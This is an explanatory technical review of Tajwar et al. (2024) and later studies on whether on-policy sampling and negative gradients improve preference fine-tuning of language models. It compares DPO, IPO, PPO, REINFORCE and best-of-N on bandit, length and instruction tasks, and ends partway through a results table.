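# Tajwar et al. (2024) on on-policy data and negative gradients in preference fine-tuning

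## What the paper compares and how it tests it

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In preference fine-tuning, they use pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the better ones. By early 2024, researchers had several methods for doing this and disagreed about how complex a method needed to be.

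Some results favoured online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and a second model scores them. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) worked best of the training methods they tried, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also put PPO ahead of DPO, a simpler method. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had reported that it matched or beat PPO without drawing new answers, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reported results comparable to PPO from a fixed dataset. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for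 Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that imitating GPT-4's answers matched or beat a pipeline that imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. They used DPO for the preference stage, so their result doesn't show how imitation compares with PPO.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of preference fine-tuning methods matter, and when. They found that it helps to train on the model's own current responses and to actively lower the probability of bad ones. Both help most when good responses are unlikely under the starting model. When good responses are already likely, supervised training can be enough.

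The nine authors worked at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google DeepMind, and four of them had also co-written the DPO paper. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, the abstract joins on-policy data and negative gradients with "and", where the preprint has "or". The experiments fit "or" better, since they test each alone as well as both together. "Suboptimal" in the title refers to poor responses. A method that only imitates filters these out, but a method that can make responses less likely learns from them, so they belong in the data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, a 2026 conference paper, challenges the advice to use on-policy data, reporting that it was three times as effective as static data for one model and 0.4 times as effective for another.

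### Preferences, rewards and the objective

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Fine-tuning starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually a model already trained on good answers with supervised learning. Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l.

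Most methods assume that some hidden reward function r(x, y) explains the labels. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 raises the chance to 88%. A *reward model* is a network that estimates r from the labelled pairs. Its training maximises the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts the reward difference into the probability that y_w is preferred.

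With a reward in hand, one could look for the policy that scores highest. The trouble is that the reward model makes mistakes, and a policy under strong pressure will find them. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

maximise: average reward of responses drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence here is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and β is the weight on this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a good response is a billion times less likely under the reference policy than a mediocre one, its reward must be about 21β higher for the best policy to make the two equally likely. Even when the reward justifies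 such a large shift, the training method still has to produce it, and the methods differ in how they do so.

DPO turns the same solution around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off the policy, as

β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. The bracketed quantity is the *implicit reward*. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a separate reward model's score and fits the policy to the labelled pairs directly, as an ordinary classification problem.

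### The methods and how the authors sort them

The supervised methods all raise the probability of selected responses but differ in how they select them. Pref-FT trains on the preferred response of each pair and ignores the other. Binary FeedME is another name for much the same procedure. Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. (In AlpacaFarm, "best-of-n" means picking the best response when the model is used, with no further training.) ReST (reinforced self-training) keeps several top responses instead of one. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps them all and weights each by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, so that good responses count for much more. Best-of-N and RWR each have an offline form, which uses a fixed dataset, and an online form, which draws fresh responses from the policy during training.

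REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method in the paper, samples responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. It normalises the scores by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, then takes one gradient step that weights each response by its normalised score. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, so the update lowers the probability of the first two even though their raw scores are positive. PPO works similarly but can take several steps on each response. To keep the extra steps stable, it limits the influence of a response whose probability has moved too far from its value at sampling.

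DPO and its relative IPO are contrastive methods. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

w · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where the weight w is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round. The second term, with its minus sign, is what Tajwar and colleagues call a *negative gradient*: it lowers the probability of a particular response. IPO has both terms too but uses a squared error, which drives the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

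Tajwar and colleagues sort all these methods by three properties. *On-policy sampling* means that the method draws new training responses from the current policy. *Sample reuse* means that it can take more than one gradient step on the same sampled response, which applies only to methods that sample.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
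| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | not applicable | yes |
| Pref-FT, Binary FeedME | no | not applicable | no |
| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N | no | not applicable | no |
| ReST, online RWR, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no |

The rows differ in more than these columns. For example, PPO needs a reward model and DPO does not, so a performance gap between them cannot be attributed to sampling alone. Tajwar et al. reduce these other differences with two hybrid methods. One is best-of-N with an added term that lowers the probability of the N − 1 losing responses. Because this loss has no lower bound, they apply the term only while a losing response's probability is above a threshold. The other is on-policy DPO (or IPO), which samples several responses from the current policy, ranks them by reward, forms pairs from the ranking and applies the usual contrastive loss.

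On-policy sampling adds no new human judgment, because the reward model that scores the new responses is trained on the same preference pairs that the offline methods use. Any benefit from sampling therefore comes from making better use of existing information, which Tajwar et al. call surprising.

### Two conditions

The paper's explanation for the conflicting results is that different studies worked under different conditions, and the authors vary two of them.

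One factor is where the reward peaks relative to the reference policy. Fine-tuning needs to do little more than sharpen the distribution if the reference policy already produces the best responses often, but it has to move probability a long way if the policy gives them almost no probability. Formally, this gap is a divergence between π_ref and the exponentiated true reward. Tajwar and colleagues use it to interpret the GPT-4 imitation result of Sharma and colleagues. They suggest that imitation was enough because the same model wrote the training answers and supplied the preferences, so the likely answers and the preferred answers roughly coincided.

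The other condition is how much the preference data overlap with the reference policy, measured as the average probability density that the reference policy gives to the responses in the dataset. A reward model is trained only on the responses in the dataset, so its scores for the policy's own responses may be wrong if the two are very different. Low overlap affects offline methods more directly, since they have little way of finding a kind of response that the dataset lacks.

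### Three test beds

The smallest test bed is a bandit problem, meaning a single choice followed immediately by a reward. The vocabulary has 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99. A prompt is one token and a response is ten, so there are 10²⁰ possible responses. The policy is a transformer with only 0.9 million parameters. Rewards come from a known formula, so there are no reward-model errors. Under the reward R1, each token a earns exp(−((a − 70)/10)²), which peaks at token 70. R2 differs only in peaking at token 20. A response's reward is the mean over its ten tokens.

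The reference policy comes from 10,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, with location −0.7 and scale 0.4. The authors restrict the draws to the interval from −1 to 1, cut the interval into 100 equal bins, and use each bin's share of the draws as the probability of one token. The curve peaks at the edge of token 15. Relative to that peak, its height at a point z is 1/(1 + ((z + 0.7)/0.4)²). Token 70 covers 0.40 to 0.42, where the height is a little more than one-ninth of the peak's. A perfect response under R1 needs ten such tokens in a row. If each position follows the same curve, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so ten 70s are roughly 4 or 5 ten-billionths as likely as ten tokens at the peak. Ten 20s, the perfect response under R2, are about half as likely as ten tokens at the peak.

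The starting scores differ just as sharply. A response made entirely of token 15 earns about 0.78 under R2 and practically nothing under R1. R1 is still easier to optimize than the figure of 4 or 5 in 10 billion suggests, because the reward is averaged over tokens. A ten-token response with one 70 and nine tokens that earn nothing gets a tenth of the maximum, so a policy can improve token by token without ever having to sample the perfect response by chance.

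The next test bed uses real language models with an artificial goal, the length of the response. Here the policy trains against a learned reward model while the authors track the true reward, which they can compute from the length. They build three versions:

- **Min Length** rewards short responses, down to a length of zero. Such responses are rare under the reference policy, but the preference data overlap well with that policy.
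- **Mode Length** rewards responses close to 203, the average length in the dataset. The reward peaks where the reference policy already puts its probability, and the data overlap well with it.
- **Skew Length** keeps the goal of Min Length but distorts the data. The authors truncate each response with 95% probability, to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, and take the remaining 5% unaltered from the reference policy.

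The paper does not test the fourth combination, in which the reward peaks in the likely region but the data overlap poorly with the reference policy. Skew Length is also an odd hard case. Truncation is meant to make the data unlike the reference policy, but it also fills them with short responses, which the reward favours. Offline methods therefore train on many high-reward responses. A dataset that lacked such responses would be a harsher test, and arguably a more realistic one.

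The full-scale tasks use general instructions and two preference datasets. For AlpacaFarm, the reference policy is Pythia-1.4B. The authors draw two responses per prompt from it and label the better one with a *gold reward model*, whose scores they treat as the truth. For UltraFeedback, they start from Mistral-7B after supervised training on GPT-3.5 responses. The preference pairs come from models of different strength, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so they range more widely than the reference policy's own output. The authors can't set the position of the reward peak in either task, though they could with length. They expect it to lie away from the reference policy's usual output because earlier work found that preference labels lean towards much longer responses. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on response length alone, and they did not measure the peak's position.

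Reward models, rather than people, scored the results. The gold reward for AlpacaFarm comes from that benchmark's model of human preferences, which both labels the training pairs and scores the finished policy, so a policy that learns the model's quirks is rewarded for them. For UltraFeedback, the gold scorer is UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model built largely on feedback from other AI systems. There is some evidence that automated judgments track human ones. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reported that UltraRM agreed with human preference labels more often than other open reward models did. Dubois and colleagues trained methods once on simulated feedback and once on human feedback, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94 for the models they had trained themselves. However, their simulation used prompted language models as annotators, whereas Tajwar and colleagues use a single reward model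 as the ground truth.

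## On-policy sampling and when it helps

Tajwar and colleagues run every method through one generic training loop, so they can vary how recently the policy generated the training responses and keep the rest the same. At the start of each round, the current policy generates several responses per prompt, B in total, and the learned reward model scores them. The loop then makes T passes over this batch before sampling again, taking one gradient step on each minibatch of M responses. Offline methods go through the same loop, but their responses come from the preference dataset.

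Raising either B or T makes the data staler. For PPO on Min Length, M is 64. If B is also 64 and T is 1, every gradient step uses responses freshly sampled from the current policy. If B is 256 and T is still 1, each round has four steps, and by the fourth the policy has changed three times since the responses were sampled. Each step still uses 64 responses that no earlier step has used, so only the age of the data differs. Raising T also reduces the amount of sampling needed, because each response is used in T steps.

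### Fresher data

In the bandit problem, Tajwar et al. trained online best-of-N with a fixed total number of samples. Small, frequent batches led to faster learning and a higher reward than large, infrequent ones. Stale samples hurt performance a lot under R1, where the best responses are very unlikely under the reference policy, and much less under R2, where they are fairly likely.

PPO behaved similarly on the length tasks, where Tajwar et al. varied the batch size B from 64 to 256. On Min Length, smaller batches led to shorter responses and so a higher true reward, even though PPO was optimising an imperfect learned reward. Fresher data also helped on Skew Length, where the gaps in learned reward were wider than on Min Length. On Mode Length, B made little difference. RWR and REINFORCE showed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs, and both reached a higher gold reward with fresher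 data on AlpacaFarm.

The Mode Length result is weaker support than it looks because the reference policy already writes responses of about the right length, so no method has much left to gain, with or without fresh data. The bandit is a better test because it leaves room to improve under both R1 and R2. If every position in a response follows the reference curve, the average reward starts at roughly 0.05 of the maximum under R1 and 0.4 under R2. Staleness still does less harm under R2.

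### Reusing samples

In the bandit, RWR generally learned more slowly with more passes over each batch (T), although T = 5 was faster than T = 2 and T = 10 was faster than T = 7. With language models on Min Length, PPO did about as well with T = 8 as with T = 1 after the same number of gradient steps, while using an eighth as many sampled responses. Online best-of-N improved when T rose from 1 to 2, but heavy sample reuse hurt it.

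Tajwar and colleagues believe that PPO tolerates reusing samples because clipping limits the effect of stale ones. Suppose clipping sets in when a response's probability has changed by 20% since sampling. A good response then stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, as does a bad response once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Extra passes over an old batch therefore lose their effect before they can do much harm. Best-of-N has no such safeguard, so every pass raises the probability of the same winning responses. This pulls the policy back towards the older version that generated them and makes it less likely to try anything new.

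Tajwar et al. offer this explanation as a belief and do not test it. It also doesn't explain why large batches slowed PPO down, since PPO clips in the same way when B is large.

### The same-data puzzle

The reward model is trained only on the pairs that DPO trains on, and this extra step can only lose information from them. It is therefore not obvious why using the reward model to score fresh samples should help.

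Any policy can serve as a reward model by using a response's log-probability as its score. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) prove that if the available reward models and policies cover the same set of functions, and optimisation is perfect, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it produces the same policy as fitting the preference pairs directly. With a further assumption about what the policies can represent, the same holds for DPO with a reference policy. Any real advantage of the two-stage method must therefore come from a failure of at least one of these assumptions.

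Some of the evidence above doesn't address the puzzle. In the bandit, a known formula scores the fresh responses, so they do add new information. In the language-model experiments, the reward model scores the responses at every value of B. These experiments show that fresher samples are better once one has a reward model, but not that a reward model and fresh samples beat direct training on the pairs.

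Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to analyze when on-policy sampling helps. They assume that the training responses come from the reference policy π_ref, and they measure how well it covers another policy π by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). *Global* coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant for every possible policy, so no response can be too rare under π_ref. *Partial* coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, provided that the learned rewards are bounded.

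Suppose, for example, that there are three possible responses and the reference policy only ever produces the first two, so the third never appears in the data. The best policy gives the third no probability. Now move a tenth of each of the first two responses' probability to the third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, which hasn't changed, so the loss stays the same. But the policy now produces a response that the reference policy never would, so the KL penalty becomes infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity.

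Online training avoids this because it computes the penalty on responses sampled from the policy itself, including the third response. If no learned reward is larger than R′ in absolute value, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β. On this account, fresh samples help because they make it possible to measure, and so limit, how far the policy has drifted, even though they add no new information about preferences.

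A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the ratios are never infinite, but they can be large enough to make the guarantee worthless. At least one of the bandit's 10²⁰ responses must have a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ or less, so the global coverage constant is at least 10²⁰.

If the penalty is what matters, DPO should improve when it gets fresh samples without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the old pairs and uses fresh samples only to compute the KL penalty. On a summarization task with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 44.4% for DPO and 50.5% for HyPO. The KL divergence from the reference was 69 for DPO and 49 for HyPO. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues concede that their theory may not explain the whole benefit of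 online training.

Swamy and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the coverage analysis, later argued that better control of the KL penalty is not the whole story. They compared offline and online training with the same DPO loss, the same starting model and the same preference pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt. A reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. These were the win rates for Pythia-1.4B:

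| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% |
| Online DPO, samples from the starting model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO, samples from the offline DPO model | 59.3% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where a policy had already learned from the pairs, yet a reward model trained on the same pairs could still improve it by almost ten points.

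Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so the first stage finds a fairly simple reward function. The second stage finds a policy that is optimal for it. The two stages therefore search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while DPO searches among all policies and needs more data to find a good one. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy could pick the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

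The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The authors first tested this with two-word summaries, where online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a hidden human summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. A reward model would need the hidden summaries to judge well on this measure, and anyone who had them could copy them out. With these labels, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

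Both results fit the prediction, but each could also have another explanation. Limiting summaries to two words also leaves far fewer possible responses, which improves coverage. On ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the overlap with a text it isn't given, and if it predicts badly, the new pairs are mislabeled. Swamy and colleagues ran experiments to rule out five rival explanations, including better regularization towards the reference policy, but grant that this is hard to do conclusively. Their account does fit the length tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, because "shorter is better" is about as simple as a reward function can be, and a reward model that has learned it can rank responses shorter than any in the data.

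### When fresh responses get new labels

Much of the later work addresses an easier question, because an outside judge adds information by labelling the fresh responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that on-policy data have a large advantage in this setting. In their version of on-policy DPO, each round draws pairs from the current policy, obtains labels that follow the true preferences, and refits the policy. Each round moves the policy towards the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative.

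Let C measure how badly the starting policy covers the target, let R bound the size of the policy's parameters, and let ε be the acceptable error in them. In the worst case, an offline method needs on the order of C/ε² labelled pairs. On-policy DPO needs on the order of C·log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. If C is a million, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the offline method needs 100 million pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 4 million, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

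The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes a labeller that applies the true preferences exactly, so it cannot resolve the same-data puzzle. In the proof, even on-policy DPO needs a first batch of about size C, so sampling from the current policy doesn't remove the difficulty of starting with a policy that rarely produces good responses.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how fresh the data need to be for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with DPO. Every s gradient steps, they updated the copy that generates the responses to match the model being trained. Training is fully online when s = 1. In the offline version, the starting model generates all the responses in advance. A program checked answers to maths problems, and an existing reward model scored responses to general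 instructions.

On the maths benchmark Math500, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training, 58.9% with s = 100 and 58.7% with s = 1. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare answers to general instructions with reference answers, and corrects the score for length. The win rate there rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline training, 81.6% with s = 10 and 83.1% with s = 1. Training on general instructions was unstable with s = 100, though the paper attributes this partly to its settings for that task.

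So the data had to be refreshed, but not at every step. Tajwar and colleagues found in their PPO experiments that responses only three steps old slowed learning, which seems at odds with this result. But they compared progress at a given step, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared finished models. The losses also differ: DPO can train on responses from any source, whereas PPO's update assumes that they come from a recent policy.

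### When static data do better

The static responses in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline condition and in Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm data came from the starting model itself. When static data comes from a stronger model, it can work better than on-policy data.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either static pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs the model generated at the start of that round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table shows how many points each round added to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

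| Model | Earlier round | Gain from static pairs | Gain from on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | static | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | on-policy | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | none | +0.2 | −1.6 |

The first two rows give the paper's headline ratios of 3 and 0.4. The Zephyr result matters most here because its starting model is nearly the one Tajwar and colleagues used for UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B after supervised training on chat data. The Phi-2 results count for less because the differences are small and the win rates very low. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B also gained from static pairs (+1.8) and lost from on-policy ones (−0.6).

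In these results, the weaker models did not gain the most from on-policy data in the first round. This goes against the simplest reading of Tajwar et al. (2024), which is that on-policy data help most when good responses are unlikely under the starting model. The likely reason is that UltraFeedback contains answers from models such as GPT-4 that a weak model would almost never write itself. A weak chat model's own samples may not contain anything better to learn from, whereas in the bandit and length tasks a policy can improve one token at a time, so its samples always include something slightly better.

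Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training, in which a model first needs diverse responses to learn what the preferences are and later needs high-quality ones. To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of who wrote the data, they trained Zephyr on response pairs written by Llama-3, which were higher in quality but less diverse than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs added only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses. After a round on static data, they added 8.6, well above the 3.0 from more static data but below the 12.5 from Zephyr's own responses. Quality therefore explains part of the second-round advantage of on-policy data, but not all of it.

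Tajwar et al. also propose a test for choosing the data that takes little compute. For each prompt, PairRM compares two responses from the current model with two from the static dataset, and the source that wins more often supplies the data for the next round. The model's own responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The test picked the better source for eight of the nine starting points across these three models. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the model's own responses won 58% of the comparisons but static pairs still helped more.

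Whether on-policy data helps also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO and changed only the source of the preference pairs. They use "on-policy" loosely, for responses drawn once from the starting model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs gave a higher win rate than UltraFeedback pairs on maths (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one on creative writing (by 2.9) and recommendations (by 3.3). Each figure comes from one subset of AlpacaEval 2.0, so the smaller differences could be noise.

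Over the whole benchmark, this model scored almost the same with on-policy pairs (27.3%) as with static ones (27.9%). Sun and colleagues had found a threefold advantage for on-policy data with the previous version of the model and the same static dataset and benchmark. The two studies used different models to label the pairs, and their training settings may also have differed, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on more than the starting model and the task.

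Li and Khashabi got their best results by mixing on-policy and static pairs equally while keeping the total number of pairs the same. The mixture reached 29.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the other model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had only supervised training, it reached 20.6%, compared with 15.2% for on-policy pairs alone and 14.2% for static pairs alone.

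## The negative gradient and where the probability goes

Fresh samples change which responses a method learns from. A separate question is what the method does with the bad ones. DPO raises the preferred response in a pair and lowers the dispreferred one, and the weight on this step is

β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w))

where r̂ is the implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the σ term is 0.5. If the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher, the term falls to 0.12, and the pair has little further effect. If it is 2 lower, the term rises to 0.88.

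The weight depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. DPO's loss is the same whether the preferred response's log-probability rises by 20 while the dispreferred one's stays the same, or the two fall by 10 and 30 respectively, so the loss doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely.

IPO aims at a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the two responses, which Tajwar and colleagues set to 10 in the bandit problem. If the gap exceeds this target, the weight changes sign and the update narrows the gap.

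REINFORCE and PPO also make below-average responses less likely, because normalisation turns their scores negative. The usual reason for normalising is to reduce noise in the gradient, so this effect is something of a by-product.

### Offline tests

To isolate the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues compared methods that all train on fixed data. In the bandit, the reference policy generated ten responses per prompt. IPO, trained on pairs of these responses, found a better policy than best-of-N or RWR. In the most informative comparison, they changed best-of-N only by adding a term that lowers the probability of the nine losing responses. Best-of-N then improved a lot under both reward functions and nearly caught up with IPO.

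RWR is only weak evidence that bad responses are of little use without a negative gradient. It trains on all ten responses, but Tajwar et al. usually set its temperature to 0.1. At this setting, a response one standard deviation above the average gets about 22,000 times the weight of an average one, so RWR is close to best-of-N.

A policy that fits the best-of-ten data exactly can make a response at most ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because the response must first appear among ten draws. Imitation therefore struggles under R1, where the best responses start out so rare that a tenfold increase hardly matters. IPO's target, by contrast, multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one by about 22,000.

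The advantage was smaller under R2, where good responses are already likely. In a simpler version of the bandit with one-token responses, best-of-N even beat IPO under R2. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that imitation does well enough when there are so few possible responses.

In the language-model tests, DPO produced much shorter responses than Pref-FT on Min Length and Skew Length, while the two did about equally well on Mode Length. DPO also raised the gold reward more on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. These comparisons are less clean than the best-of-N one because, besides including the push-down term, DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and measures progress relative to the reference policy.

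### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Tajwar and colleagues then tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses during training. DPO widened the margin between them, whereas under Pref-FT the margin mostly settled near zero. Pref-FT raised the probability of both responses, even though it trains only on the preferred one. The two responses answer the same prompt and often share much of their wording, so training on one makes the other more likely.

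In one full-scale task, Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the dispreferred one. In the other, Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, it lowered both, and the margin widened only because the dispreferred response's probability fell faster. The lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either. This shift can help on a task such as Min Length, because moving away from long responses can lead to ones shorter than any in the data.

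Tajwar et al. attribute the difference to dataset size, model capacity and how different the two responses are. In UltraFeedback, a GPT-4 answer may be paired with a GPT-3.5 answer, and a large enough model can raise the probability of one while lowering that of the other. The AlpacaFarm responses come from a single small model and are more alike. A bandit experiment supports the explanation based on dataset size. With few prompts, IPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the dispreferred ones, but with many prompts both probabilities fell. The full-scale comparison can't separate the effects of model capacity and response similarity, because the model and the dataset changed together.

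If the reference policy exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. The average change is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever π differs from π_ref. Tajwar and colleagues credit this result to concurrent work. They point out that typical training doesn't meet the condition, and that the log-probability of preferred responses often falls anyway.

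*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyzes the DPO loss by treating the probabilities of the two responses as free variables. The loss depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so it is most sensitive to the smaller one. In some regions, a gradient step quickly raises the probability of the preferred response while barely changing that of the other. Once training has made the dispreferred response the less likely of the two, however, a step lowers its probability faster than it raises that of the preferred response. The analysis leaves out shared parameters, through which a change to one response's probability also changes the other's.

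### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explained where the lost probability goes. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. A gradient step that pushes down one token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

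The table works through a case with four options, using one gradient step on the logits with a learning rate of 1.

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, takes less than one percentage point from it. Yet A gains more than ten points, mostly from B and C, which the update didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the model is already confident and the option being pushed down is very unlikely. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the other options.

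This gives a reason to use on-policy data that doesn't depend on reward models or coverage. Responses written by people or other models often have low probability under the policy, so pushing them down mainly raises the probability of responses that were already likely. A response sampled from the policy is more likely to be one of those high-probability responses. Squeezing can still happen, because the policy will sometimes sample B or D. But if the update pushed down every sampled option equally, the changes to the logits would cancel out on average, because the policy samples each option in proportion to its probability.

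Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, including UltraFeedback. They tracked the preferred and dispreferred responses along with rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random text. During DPO, almost all of these became less likely. Rephrasings of the dispreferred response fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, so the model was still learning the preference.

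To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's top choice for each next token, given the prompt and the preferred response so far. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred response from about −130 to −90. A string of top choices isn't necessarily a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

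As a counterintuitive remedy, they also trained the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before starting DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses less unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the resulting model to one with the usual preparation.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
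| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The remedy made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, as the squeezing account predicts. The extra training data alone would not explain this pattern. However, these experiments used fixed pairs, so they support the case for on-policy data only indirectly.

Squeezing only partly explains why preferred responses lose probability. If DPO trains a model to choose between fixed options with independent logits, the upward and downward steps cancel for every option outside the pair, and the preferred option always gains probability. The cancellation fails in a language model because the two responses diverge after a few tokens, and the model then predicts each response's later tokens from different text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the squeezing effect becomes more complicated when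 the upward and downward steps act together.

The results of Tajwar and colleagues also don't fit a simple version of the account. The AlpacaFarm pairs came from the starting model, so they should have caused less squeezing than the UltraFeedback pairs, but the preferred response became less likely with AlpacaFarm and not with UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that fixed pairs don't stay on-policy. Once DPO has made a response unlikely, pushing it down further causes more squeezing. Model capacity may matter too, since Ren and Sutherland's small models lost probability on preferred responses even with UltraFeedback, where Mistral-7B gained it.

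### Combining the negative gradient with on-policy sampling

Tajwar and colleagues combined on-policy sampling with a negative gradient by applying the DPO or IPO loss to pairs sampled from the current policy. The table gives their final results, with the spread in parentheses, and the time each method took to converge. The bandit task uses R1 and IPO, and the length tasks use DPO. In the length tasks, shorter responses are better, and the ideal length is zero.

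| Method | Bandit reward | Min Length | Time | Skew Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO/IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.3 h | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.12 h |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 4.84 h | 15.8 (11.1) | 7.26 h |
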